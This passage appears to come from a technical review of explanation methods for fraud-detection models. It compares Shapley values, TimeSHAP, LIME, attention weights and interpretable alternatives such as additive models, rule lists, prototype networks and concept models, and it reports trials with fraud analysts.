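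The login has the highest attention weight and the payment the lowest. By Shapley value, the login is the strongest evidence against fraud, and the payment contributes +0.28 to the score. Most of this comes from the two orders in which the payment is added first and raises the score from 0.05 to 0.80. Deleting the payment from the actual history lowers the score by only 0.04, to 0.37. An analyst who reads "+0.28" as "without this payment the score would be 0.13" therefore greatly underestimates that score.

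Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, proved that neither attention weights nor the changes from deleting one event at a time can equal a network's Shapley values, except in a degenerate case. (In the example those changes add up to −0.21, not 0.36.) They also proved that attention flow, the variant that treats weights as the capacities of pipes, does produce Shapley values within each layer, but these values divide up the flow of attention, not the fraud score. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) calls its own version of the correspondence trivial and suggests that the original construction may break the rule that inputs with equal effects get equal values.

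### From three events to a real history

With 28 events, the average at the South American bank, there are 268 million possible sets to score. The usual way around this is *SHAP*, a family of methods that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. Its general-purpose version, KernelSHAP, scores a random sample of sets and fits a linear model to the results:

$$g(z) = w_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i z_i, \qquad \pi(z) = \frac{m-1}{\binom{m}{|z|}\,|z|\,(m-|z|)}$$

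Here $z_i$ is 1 if event $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, $|z|$ is the number of events present, and $\pi(z)$ is the weight of each set in the fit. If the fit covers every set, the coefficients $w_i$ are exactly the Shapley values. Sets with nearly all events present or nearly all absent get the most weight. With ten events, a set containing one event gets 70 times the weight of a set containing five.

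*LIME*, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, is a slightly older method that also fits a simple model to altered inputs. It gives more weight to inputs close to the original, and its coefficients don't have to add up to a set total. They describe the simple model, so *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) advises checking how well that model imitates the real one near the case being explained. The fit can be poor. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, the typical LIME model accounted for about 54% of the variation in the real model's scores, and a fifth of the LIME models accounted for less than 50%.

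Standard KernelSHAP alters only the event that the model is currently scoring. In a recurrent network, that event would get all the credit, even if the network's summary of the past had caused the alert. Bento and colleagues built TimeSHAP to solve this by altering the history itself. They also considered treating the summary as one extra field, but the whole past would then share a single Shapley value. If the history is laid out as a table with a column for each event and a row for each field, TimeSHAP removes an event by replacing its column with average values from the training data. It removes a field by replacing its row, so the amount, for example, becomes average in every event. It can also replace a single cell, such as the amount of the latest payment.

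Long histories would still take too much computation, so TimeSHAP groups the old events. Starting from the latest event and moving back, it splits the history into a newer and an older part and calculates exact Shapley values for the two, which takes only four model scores. Once the older part's value falls below a tolerance, TimeSHAP treats everything in it as one event. When explaining cells, it keeps separate only those where an important event meets an important field, and groups the rest. In a history of 60 events and 10 fields, with two important events and three important fields, this leaves 13 groups instead of 600 cells.

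### The account-takeover model

Bento and colleagues applied TimeSHAP to a bank's model for detecting account takeovers, a recurrent network trained on about 20 million events. Around 70% were logins, 20% transactions and 10% enrolments (account changes such as a new device or password). On the test data, the model caught 79.9% of fraud at a false alarm rate of 0.89%.

The latest event accounted for 41% of the score on average, and earlier events for the other 59%. Most of that 59% came from the four events just before the latest one, though some alerts depended on events up to twenty steps back. The event immediately before the transaction counted for less than its neighbours because it was often a login.

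In one alert, the model gave a score of 0.84 to the last transaction in a history of 286 events, but the transaction itself contributed only 0.001. An enrolment four events earlier contributed 0.48, and the login and two transactions that followed it contributed 0.05, 0.09 and 0.24. These events fit the familiar enrolment-login-transaction pattern, and the enrolment came from a location the customer had not used before. The high score came from these earlier events, so an analyst who looked only at the last transaction would have found nothing to explain the alert.

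Another alert had a score of 0.57. One cell out of more than 2,000, the amount of the latest transaction, contributed 0.21. A field describing the internet address also ranked high, although its value was common in the data. The researchers looked up the address and found that it belonged to a cloud hosting provider, which the bank's experts considered suspicious.

The client's age contributed 0.090 on average, almost as much as the type of event. This finding preceded the audit of false alarms among older clients and gave the researchers a reason to look at age, which is probably the most valuable result of the exercise. The audit was needed to compare error rates, because a model can use age and still make mistakes equally often in every age group.

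The rest of the evidence is weaker, because Bento and colleagues report no deletion test to show whether the explanations were faithful as well as plausible.

### What takes the place of an absent event

The three-event example left out absent events, whereas TimeSHAP would replace them with average events. Suppose an average event has a score of 0.05 and takes over the weight of the event it replaces. The empty history still scores 0.05 and the full one 0.41, but the Shapley values change greatly.

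| Event | Attention weight | Shapley value if absent events drop out | Shapley value if average events replace them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | 0.6 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| Change of details | 0.3 | +0.41 | +0.255 |
| Payment | 0.1 | +0.28 | +0.075 |

The login's contribution changes sign between the two columns. Its score of 0.1 is slightly higher than an average event's, so it counts slightly towards fraud when compared with one. Compared with no event, it counts heavily against fraud because it dilutes the scores of the other two events. Both columns are correct Shapley values for the same model and history, and both add up to 0.36. An analyst would presumably treat the login quite differently depending on which column they saw.

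Sarpong and Commey consider this choice often the most consequential in the method. Besides a single reference such as TimeSHAP's average event, they describe two options. A *marginal* calculation fills the absent fields with values from other records, regardless of what the remaining fields contain. A *conditional* calculation uses only values consistent with the remaining fields. The two give the same result only if the fields are independent, which is rarely true of payment records.

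The marginal version can require the model to score nonsensical inputs, such as a login with a transfer amount. The conditional version avoids this, but it can give a large value to a field that the model doesn't use. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work that established this. Suppose a bank removes age from its model, but age correlates with the type of phone, which the model still uses. Conditional Shapley values could then show age as an important reason for alerts. In a discrimination audit, this might be informative if the auditor wants to know what the model's scores are associated with, but misleading if the auditor wants to know which fields the model uses.

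Shapley values of zero also need careful interpretation. Two fields in the account-takeover data had a Shapley value of zero for every alert. Bento and colleagues found that each field had the same value in every history, so replacing it with its average changed nothing. The zeros therefore don't show how the model would behave if those fields varied.

As a remedy, Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution. The checklist would at least let a reader see what the numbers measure, but it gives a bank no basis for choosing a background.

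### Correlated and repeated events

In the earlier takeover example, one version of a model relied on a new device and another on a change of details. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs usually occur together, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof was checked in the proof assistant Lean. In the takeover example, a ranking that is faithful to both versions has to put the device first for one and the change of details first for the other, so it is not stable. A ranking that stays the same is unfaithful to one of them. Leaving the two inputs unranked makes the ranking incomplete. The proof doesn't depend on how the ranking is produced, so it covers attention weights as well as Shapley values.

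For boosted trees, a common type of fraud model, the paper derives a ratio of $1/(1-\rho^2)$ between the attributions of two inputs with correlation $\rho$, before an empirical correction. At a correlation of 0.9, the ratio is more than five to one. The paper proposes averaging attributions over an ensemble of models and accepting ties between correlated inputs. A bank would then have to train several models, and the averaged explanation would no longer describe only the model that raised the alert.

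Shapley values handle repeated events fairly well. In the earlier example of ten identical payment attempts and a login, deleting any one attempt hardly changed the score of 0.79. If an empty history again scores 0.05, each attempt gets a Shapley value of 0.094 and the login gets −0.20. The attempts get credit because Shapley values average over all orders of adding the events, including those in which an attempt is added when few of the others are present.

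However, grouping the attempts changes the values. The ten separate values add up to 0.94, but if the ten attempts count as one event, the group gets 0.77 and the login only −0.03. Bento and colleagues describe a group's value as the sum of its members' values, which isn't true in general. TimeSHAP groups only old events whose joint value is small, so the error is probably small most of the time. But a joint value can also be small because a very suspicious old event and a very reassuring one cancel out, and then the explanation shows neither event.

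### Sampling error and computing time

The median history in the account-takeover data had about 139 events. TimeSHAP scored 32,000 sets of events for each explanation, around $10^{-36}$ per cent of the possible sets for a history of that length. Bento and colleagues measured how much the results depended on which sets were drawn by running the procedure ten times and dividing the standard deviation of the values by their mean.

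| Tolerance for grouping old events | Median number of events left | Histories short enough for exact values | Standard deviation divided by mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grouping | 138.5 | 10% | 1.71 |
| 0.01 | 23 | 36.5% | 1.09 |
| 0.025 (their choice) | 14 | 58.3% | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 78.8% | 0.68 |

Even at the chosen tolerance, the typical spread between runs was about as large as the value itself. Events with values near zero may account for much of this, because dividing the spread by a tiny mean gives a large ratio. Still, a bank that stores one run in a case file should know whether the same event would have ranked first in a second run.

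Models made of decision trees avoid the problem, because the TreeExplainer algorithm can use the trees' structure to compute exact values quickly. In *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, Uddin and Aziz (2026) compared it with the approximate methods that neural networks need, using data on 590,540 online card payments. They drew 30 random samples of 200 payments, ranked the fields by importance in each, and measured the agreement between the rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.99 for XGBoost, a widely used tree model, but 0.50 for an LSTM and 0.51 for a transformer. Two versions of SHAP applied to the same LSTM produced rankings with a correlation of only 0.49.

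Their deletion tests are harder to interpret. Uddin and Aziz dismiss the LSTM's explanations partly because its detection score was only 0.49, near chance, when it used just its top five fields. But XGBoost scored 0.50 on the same test. Removing the LSTM's top five fields also hurt its performance far more than removing its top ten (0.55 compared with 0.07), which makes little sense if the ranking and the measurement are both sound. The tree model's advantage in stability is convincing, but its advantage in faithfulness is much less so.

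Tree models are also faster to explain. *ChequeMark* (2026), a system for detecting fraudulent business deposits, computes exact Shapley values for its tree models in real time. TimeSHAP is much slower on a large network. If a bank ran 32,000 scores one after another on a model that took 47 milliseconds per score, as Ant International's does, an explanation would take 25 minutes. Running many scores at once would greatly shorten this, but probably not to 250 milliseconds.

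A bank that intervenes in 0.5% of payments, as Ant does, needs to compute explanations only for those, and an analyst who opens a case some minutes later won't notice the wait for the explanation. Scoring longer stretches of a history as single units also saves time. *ShapeX* (2025) does this for general time series by learning characteristic shapes and explaining the segments that match them. With a simplified calculation, the computing time for each segment grows in proportion to the number of segments.

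### When SHAP and LIME disagree

In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists said they encountered explanations that contradict each other in their daily work. In fraud detection the choice is usually between SHAP and LIME. *Evaluation of explainable artificial intelligence techniques* (De Lima and Pisani, 2026) compared the two on three sets of card transactions and five types of model and concluded that SHAP did better overall. It counted how many of the ten most important fields in a logistic regression, a simple model with one readable weight per field, were also in each method's top ten for individual frauds.

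The last column below is not in their paper. It gives the overlap one would expect from picking ten fields at random.

| Data | Fields | SHAP | LIME | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European card payments | 30 | 52–74% | 54–67% | 33% |
| Online card payments | 19 | 39–66% | 40–59% | 53% |
| Artificial card payments | 12 | 84–87% | 81–82% | 83% |

On the artificial data, any two lists of ten out of twelve fields share at least eight, so the high percentages there mean almost nothing. On the online payments, both methods did worse than chance for three of the five models. A random forest may rely on different fields from a logistic regression, so this needn't be a failure of SHAP or LIME. Even when SHAP explained the logistic regression itself, the overlap was only 65% to 87%. A field with a large weight contributes little to the prediction for a payment where its value is ordinary,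 and SHAP correctly ranks it low there. The comparison therefore measures how closely explanations match the fields a particular model relies on in general, and it doesn't show which method is more faithful.

Studies also disagree about which explanation method is most stable. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found SHAP generally more stable than LIME. On German credit data, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found LIME the most stable of six methods, although it shared only six of its top ten fields with the versions of SHAP. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, sorting numerical fields into bands and retraining the model shifted SHAP's values almost three times as much as LIME's. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) left both methods out of its main analysis because they fell below its threshold for acceptable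 robustness on a neural network for bank and home-credit data. These studies define stability differently and use different models, so their results may all be right, and a bank would have to run its own test.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods one of the goals of training and lets developers choose how much disagreement to tolerate. An analyst would then see fewer contradictions. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, and a developer who rewards agreement removes one of the few warning signs that don't require a separate test.

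### Deception and leakage

Developers can manipulate Shapley explanations as well as attention. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how to build a biased model whose explanations from both methods look harmless. The attack works because both methods run the model on artificial inputs, which the model can learn to recognise and treat differently. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence. TimeSHAP's inputs would probably be easy to recognise, since real customers don't produce histories in which many events are identical and exactly average. More realistic replacement events should make recognition harder. Deletion tests that rely on artificial histories are vulnerable to the same attack.

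Shapley values can also leak information about whether a transaction was in the model's training data. In *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems*, Gul and Homayounvala (2026) trained an attacker to infer this from a transaction's Shapley values. The attacker was right 61.67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is close to a worst case, because they deliberately chose settings that make a model memorise its training data and gave the attacker correct answers to learn from. The leak matters mainly to banks that share explanations with each other or with outside firms.

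### Questions that an attribution cannot answer

Suppose a model's only input is the payment amount. The Shapley value of the amount is then the score minus the average score. If a $500 payment scores 0.41 and the average is 0.05, the amount gets +0.36. A customer can't tell from this value whether a slightly smaller payment would have looked safer. It would have if the model's score rises steadily with the amount. But another model's score could peak at $400 and then decline, and that model could give $500 the same score and have the same average. The amount would still get +0.36, but a $450 payment would have looked more suspicious.

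Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this is a general problem. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. The values must add up to the score minus a baseline, and when inputs don't interact, each one's value must depend on that input alone. SHAP has both properties. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, as it is for ordinary neural networks, then for any attribution value and any behaviour near the case there is a model that has both. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore can't reliably tell a model whose score rises with the input from one whose score falls. In the terms of a medical test,

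$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

and a coin toss does just as well.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and real models might behave better, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, one of which concerned credit approval. They used SHAP to infer whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. In almost all the experiments, these inferences were close to random guessing. Plain gradients and LIME, which use only the model's behaviour near the case being explained, sometimes did much better on tabular data, though not reliably.

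The theorem does not cover local methods such as gradients, so it is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's description of it as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a few reasonable requirements at once. It also doesn't invalidate Shapley values, which still divide the score exactly relative to a background. It is a mistake, however, to use that division to predict what would happen if something changed.

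To find out whether a small change in a field matters, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the field repeatedly and checking the model's scores. If the score can't change faster than the field, their formula implies that five random tries have a better than 90% chance of detecting a change of at least 0.01 in the score when the field moves by up to 0.05. The number of tries needed grows very quickly when several fields are changed together, reaching about 20,000 for ten fields.

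A *counterfactual explanation* reports the result of such a search, usually the smallest change that would have avoided the alert. In the three-event history with an alert threshold of 0.4, the score falls to 0.37 without the payment and to 0.20 without the change of details, so removing either event would have avoided the alert. Each statement is true of the model and can be checked by running it once more. ChequeMark applies a related idea to networks of accounts. It uses gradients to find the counterparties that most influence a client's risk score, and these may point an investigator to a fraud ring.

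A counterfactual doesn't divide the score among the inputs, and a prediction usually has many possible counterfactuals. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, importance rankings from DiCE, a popular counterfactual generator, were barely more stable than random ones. Two customers with nearly identical payments could therefore be given different reasons, both true. The reason given for a block may also be something the customer can't undo, such as an old change of address.

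## Fraud models designed to be readable without a separate explanation

Banks need Shapley values and deletion tests because nobody can read the network that produces the score. They could instead use a model that people can read directly. The best-known argument for doing so is Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018).

### Rudin's argument and the reply from fraud detection

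Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that a separate explanation can never be completely faithful. If it were, it would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and its reader can't tell when. Even an explanation that always agrees with the model can mislead, because it can reproduce the model's predictions from different inputs. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race, only factors that correlate with it.

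She also criticizes attention maps for images. In her example, the map highlights almost the same parts of a photograph as evidence for a Siberian husky and for a flute. Attention weights on a transaction history have the same problem.

Rudin argues that, contrary to common belief, a readable model need not be less accurate, at least for data with meaningful fields. When she helped predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the team gained more from understanding the results and correcting the data. In Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. She therefore suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021)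 gives a stricter version of this rule, in which the deployer must prove that no such model exists. A bank could hardly prove this, because it could never try every possible model.

The usual reply is that accuracy is also a duty, because a missed fraud costs somebody money and a false alarm blocks a genuine customer. Martins, Bravo and colleagues (2024), in *RIFF*, add that false alarms erode customers' trust and overload the staff who review them. In Ant International's trial, where each model made real decisions, Han and colleagues found that the transformer's rate of chargebacks (refunds of disputed payments) was 28% lower than the older tree model's.

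But Rudin's rule allows a black box if it is more accurate, so the disagreement is mostly about how much accuracy a readable model would lose. Ant's trial doesn't measure that loss, because the older model combines many decision trees and isn't readable either.

Readable models may also be easier to evade. A fraudster who learns that a rule counts payments in the last hour can wait an hour before making the next one. Rudin argues that a system people can game was probably badly designed, since raising a credit score, for example, should require becoming more creditworthy. This argument is less convincing for fraud, because waiting an hour doesn't make the payment any less fraudulent. Still, a bank can let an auditor read its model without publishing it.

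### Additive models and short rule lists

An additive model starts from summaries of the history, such as the number of payments in the last hour. It looks up a number for each summary on a learned curve and adds the numbers together. Fazel, Bakhtiary and Bigdeli (2026), in *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with an Optimized Explainable Boosting Machine*, use a version that also has terms for pairs of fields. For a fraud probability $p$, it has the form

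$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

Training builds the curves from many small corrections, one field at a time.

Suppose the starting value $\beta_0$ is −6. Five payments in the last hour add 2.5, an unusually large amount adds 1.5 and a new device adds 1.2. The combination of a new device and many payments adds another 0.8. The total is 0, which corresponds to a score of 0.5. Without the combination term, the score would be 0.31.

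An auditor can read these numbers exactly and also read the curves for payments that never raised an alert. If the account-takeover model from the previous section had been additive, its age curve would have shown the effect of age before anyone examined an alert. The South American bank's attention model is additive in a weaker sense, since its event contributions add up to the score but an opaque network produces each event's score.

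Rule lists are simpler still. Martins and colleagues, at Feedzai, train decision trees on past payments and turn each path through a tree into a candidate rule, such as "more than five payments in the last hour and a device first seen today". Their method then picks the rule with the highest precision on a separate sample, sets aside the payments that rule covers, and picks the next. It stops when the rules together flag 1% of genuine payments, the maximum allowed. On one company's transactions, a version of the method needed only three or four rules on average, compared with 13 that data scientists had tuned by hand.

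For each alert, an auditor can see which rule applied and check it against the record. However, the published method applies the last rule only with a certain probability in order to meet the 1% limit exactly, so two identical payments could get different decisions. A bank would presumably leave out this random step.

Both designs are only as readable as their inputs. Fazel and colleagues used a public set of European card payments in which 28 of the 30 fields are anonymous mixtures of the original ones. In their example of a detected fraud, the largest contribution came from a field called V14. An auditor can verify that contribution but can't tell what it means. The model's tuned settings also allow 20 pairs of fields. Together with the 18 fields they selected, that could mean 38 charts to read, whereas Rudin suggests that people can handle about seven things at once.

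A simple formula can hide a complicated input in other ways. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) reports strong performance from a linear model whose inputs are the output of Revolut's payment transformer. An auditor could read every coefficient of the linear model, but each one multiplies a number that the transformer computed from the whole history.

### Prototype networks

A prototype network compares a new case with a small set of learned examples. In *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (Ming, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a recurrent network first converts a sequence into a list of numbers $h$. The model then measures how similar $h$ is to each prototype $p_k$ and makes its prediction from the similarities. A simple version for fraud would be

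$$a_k = e^{-\lVert h - p_k \rVert^2}, \qquad \text{score} = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_k w_k a_k\Big)$$

Suppose a history has a similarity of 0.8 to a known account takeover, which has weight 3, and 0.3 to an ordinary payday, which has weight −2. If $b$ is −1, the total is 2.4 − 0.6 − 1 = 0.8, and the score is 0.69.

Training also matches each prototype to the closest real sequence in the data, as *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (2024) explains, so an analyst could look at an actual past case. Experts can also edit the prototypes. But the computation needed for training grows with the square of the sequence length, which is a problem for histories with hundreds of events. Ming and colleagues' applications include car faults, heart recordings and text, but not payment fraud.

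Past cases make a model readable only if its score depends on them. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (2019) describes a system that adds similar past cases to a black-box model's alerts but doesn't use them to compute the score. Fraud analysts at a Dutch bank tried it out. A prototype network computes its score by summing a transaction history's similarities to the network's prototypes, and an auditor can check that sum.

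The auditor can't tell why the similarity is 0.8. The two histories might share a suspicious sequence of events, or only a time of day. The network measures similarity between its internal lists of numbers, and Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that this can differ greatly from human judgments of similarity. Specially crafted noise, or even the traces of ordinary image compression, could mislead the prototype network they tested. *This looks like what?* (2025) suggests changing one property of the input, such as colour, and checking whether the prototype still matches. A bank could do the same with the device or the amount, but it would then be back to testing a network by altering its inputs.

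Giusti, Casu and colleagues presented a prototype network for card fraud in *Causal Prototype Attention Classifier* (2025). It has one prototype for fraud and one for genuine payments, each representing the centre of its class. An auditor can read a payment's distance from each prototype but has no past case to look at. The fields are also the same anonymous mixtures that Fazel and colleagues used.

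### Concept-based models

A concept-based model predicts concepts that fraud analysts use, such as suspicious devices, high speed ordering and good customer histories, as an intermediate step towards its decision. In *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge* (Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020), a neural network predicts a value for each concept from a payment's fields, and a final layer calculates the fraud decision from these values. Training reduces errors in both the concepts and the decision.

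The training data needs concept labels, which banks rarely have. Balayan and colleagues, also at Feedzai, created them from an online retailer's existing fraud rules. For example, a payment that triggered the rule for trying several cards in a week was labeled "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment". They used about 300 such links between rules and labels to label 9.3 million payments.

An auditor can read the concept values and, if the final layer is simple, see how each one affects the score. The auditor can also change "suspicious device" to "no" and recalculate the score. These steps give a useful explanation only if the value stands for a suspicious device.

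In Balayan and colleagues' test, the model's values for concepts often didn't match analysts' judgments. They measured the chance that a payment labelled with a concept gets a higher value for that concept than a payment without the label. Guessing would give 0.5. The average across concepts was 0.84 on labels made from the rules but only 0.54 on labels from three fraud analysts. Training on the analysts' feedback raised the latter average to 0.61, but the score for "good customer history" fell from 0.43 to 0.33. Payments that analysts labelled as having a good customer history therefore tended to get lower values for that concept than other payments.

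Even accurate concepts can carry hidden information, a problem known as *leakage*. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define it by comparing how much a predicted concept $\hat{c}_i$ and the true concept $c_i$ reveal about the outcome $y$. There is leakage if

$$I(\hat{c}_i; y) > I(c_i; y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

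For example, a network might give "suspicious device" a value of 0.9 for customers over 70 and 0.8 for younger customers with the same device. An auditor would read both as "yes", which is correct. But if the final layer computes the fraud score as $\sigma(40(\hat{c} - 0.85))$, where $\hat{c}$ is the "suspicious device" value, the older customer scores 0.88 and the younger one 0.12, so age still decides the outcome.

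Parisini and colleagues trace leakage to several causes, including an incomplete list of concepts and too little weight on learning them correctly. Leakage can't occur if the developer trains the two parts separately and rounds every concept to yes or no before the final layer. However, the model then loses any evidence that no named concept covers, such as signs of a new type of fraud. The auditor still can't see how the network decided that the device was suspicious.

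Some designs recover accuracy by letting information bypass the concepts. Even *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats such a bypass as a possible source of leakage. Other designs keep the opaque model and add concepts afterwards. Sutton, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *System and Method for Explainable Deep Learning Fraud Detection Scores*, do this for a network that processes sequences of transactions. The score keeps its accuracy, but its explanation needs the same faithfulness tests as any other post-hoc explanation.

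*DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) also explains an existing fraud model by training a second, concept-based model to imitate it. The best version reproduced the original scores with an average error of under one percentage point, but it receives the original score as one of its inputs, which makes the low error less impressive.

### What readability costs in accuracy

Published tests on fraud data show anything from almost no loss of accuracy to a large one.

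| Test | Readable design | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Fazel and colleagues, card payments | Additive model: recall 76%, precision 92% | XGBoost: recall 82%, precision 81% |
| Martins and colleagues, one company's payments, 1% false alarms | Three or four rules: recall 38% | LightGBM: recall 53% |
| Giusti and colleagues, card payments | Prototype network: recall 74%, precision 87% | XGBoost: recall about 77%, precision about 93% |
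| Moreira and colleagues, online retailer, 5% false alarms | Concept model: recall 47% | Neural network: recall 63% |

The additive model's result supports Rudin's argument. The model missed somewhat more fraud than XGBoost, but it raised fewer false alarms and ranked payments slightly better overall. However, the data contains only 492 frauds, and Fazel and colleagues used the additive model to select the 18 fields that all the models used, which may have favoured it.

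The short rule lists lost more accuracy. In Martins and colleagues' data, 70 of every 1,000 payments are fraudulent. The lists would catch 27 of these, compared with 37 for LightGBM, a boosted-tree model, and 11 for the hand-tuned rules. A company that still relies on hand-tuned rules could therefore gain both accuracy and readability by replacing them with a short rule list.

The prototype network's performance came fairly close to XGBoost's. Giusti and colleagues report a recall of 74% for their network and 89% for XGBoost, but the two figures seem to measure different things. The network's precision, recall and F1 score are consistent with one another as figures for frauds alone, whereas XGBoost's are consistent only as averages over fraudulent and genuine payments. Nearly all genuine payments are easy to classify, which raises the average. The table therefore gives XGBoost's results recalculated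 for frauds alone, which reduces the gap in recall to about three percentage points. The network's recall rose after Giusti and colleagues added artificial frauds, but they added them before splitting the data, so the validation set contained artificial frauds too.

The concept model's loss may be overstated because Moreira and colleagues appear to have trained it on a sample of 460,000 uncertain payments, while the ordinary network was trained on 4.8 million payments.

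None of these comparison models is a sequence model, and the few tests that include one have mixed results. *Representation learning with a transformer by contrastive learning for money laundering detection* (2025) compares logistic regression on tabular data with a transformer on transaction histories. At one threshold, logistic regression found about 41% of the cases and the transformer about 69%. At HSBC, *FraudTransformer* used around 500 recent events per customer and outperformed logistic regression, XGBoost and LightGBM. But the researchers had removed legitimate cases until 43% of the test data was fraud, so its precision there is a poor guide to its precision on everyday payments. In *SCAFDS*, by contrast, LightGBM had an average precision of 0.772 on online card payments, and a bidirectional LSTM only 0.382.

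Logistic regression is the only readable model in these three comparisons, and it represents such models weakly because it can't learn curved relationships or combinations of inputs unless someone adds them by hand. A fair test would give an additive model carefully designed summaries of the same histories that the sequence model receives, then compare the two on later months at the same false alarm rate. None of the studies above does this. The public card data that Fazel and colleagues used can't support such a test, because it has no customer or card identifier to link transactions into a history.

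Rudin also proposed a weaker requirement, that organisations introducing a black box report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This would be a modest request for a bank that already has the transaction histories and fraud labels, and the bank could then measure the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on its own payments instead of relying on a general argument about it.

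## Whether explanations help fraud analysts decide

A fraud analyst may have less than a minute per payment, while an auditor can spend days following a model's calculation. An explanation is useful to the analyst only if it leads to better or faster decisions, and two trials with professional analysts have directly tested whether explanations do so.

### What the analyst does

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, describe how a large online retailer reviews payments for fraud. A model scores each payment from 0 to 1,000. The retailer automatically approves payments that score under 500 (82.1% of them) and declines those over 617 (3.2%). Analysts review the rest. They scroll through the addresses, the items, the device and its location, and the history of the card or account, then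 approve the payment, decline it, or escalate it to a senior analyst, who may contact the customer.

Analysts at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, have more time. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that each week three full-time analysts there investigate about 100 suspected money mules (people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen funds). That leaves more than an hour per case. Ten seconds spent reading an explanation would hardly matter at OCBC, but would noticeably slow the retailer's analysts.

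An explanation could help analysts decide more accurately, decide faster, or see when the model is wrong. The last is probably the most valuable, because an analyst who always agreed with the model would add nothing to the model's decisions.

### Two trials with the same three analysts

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) describes the first trial, in which three of the retailer's analysts reviewed 1,300 past payments that the model had been unsure about, half of them fraudulent. The analysts judged 200 from the payment data alone, 200 with the model's score added, and 300 with each of three kinds of explanation: SHAP, LIME, and TreeInterpreter, a method for models made of decision trees. Each explanation listed the six fields with the largest attributions, in red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it. The analysts could only approve or decline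 each payment.

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the trial with the same analysts in a more realistic setting. They kept the actual fraud rate among reviewed payments, 15%, and let the analysts escalate payments. They used 500 payments for each condition and added two placebo explanations, one listing random fields and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

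| What the analysts saw | First trial: correct | First trial: seconds | Second trial: correct | Second trial: seconds | Second trial: revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62% | 60 | 77% | 79 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51% | 45 | 82% | 51 | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 60% | 46 | 82% | 67 | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 57% | 43 | 81% | 66 | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 59% | 50 | 83% | 58 | 11.6% |
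| With random fields | | | 83% | 56 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant fields | | | 81% | 62 | 9.7% |

In the first trial, the score made the analysts faster but reduced their accuracy to no better than chance. Explanations seemed to restore most of the lost accuracy, although none of them differed significantly from the score alone. In the second trial, the score improved accuracy and the explanations did not improve it further. SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower, and real explanations led to no better decisions than the placebos.

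The times in the second trial include a ten-minute penalty for each escalated payment. Without the penalty, analysts took about 44 seconds with data alone, 38 with the score, and 42 to 49 with a real explanation. So the score saved time mostly because analysts escalated fewer payments (2.2% instead of 5.9%), and the explanations added 4 to 11 seconds of reading.

### Why the conclusions differed

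Accuracy depends heavily on how much fraud is in the sample. With 15% fraud, an analyst who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured lost revenue. With the values they chose for this retailer, their formula becomes

$$\text{revenue lost} = \frac{3\,V_{\text{missed}} + 0.8\,V_{\text{blocked}}}{4\,V_{\text{genuine}}}$$

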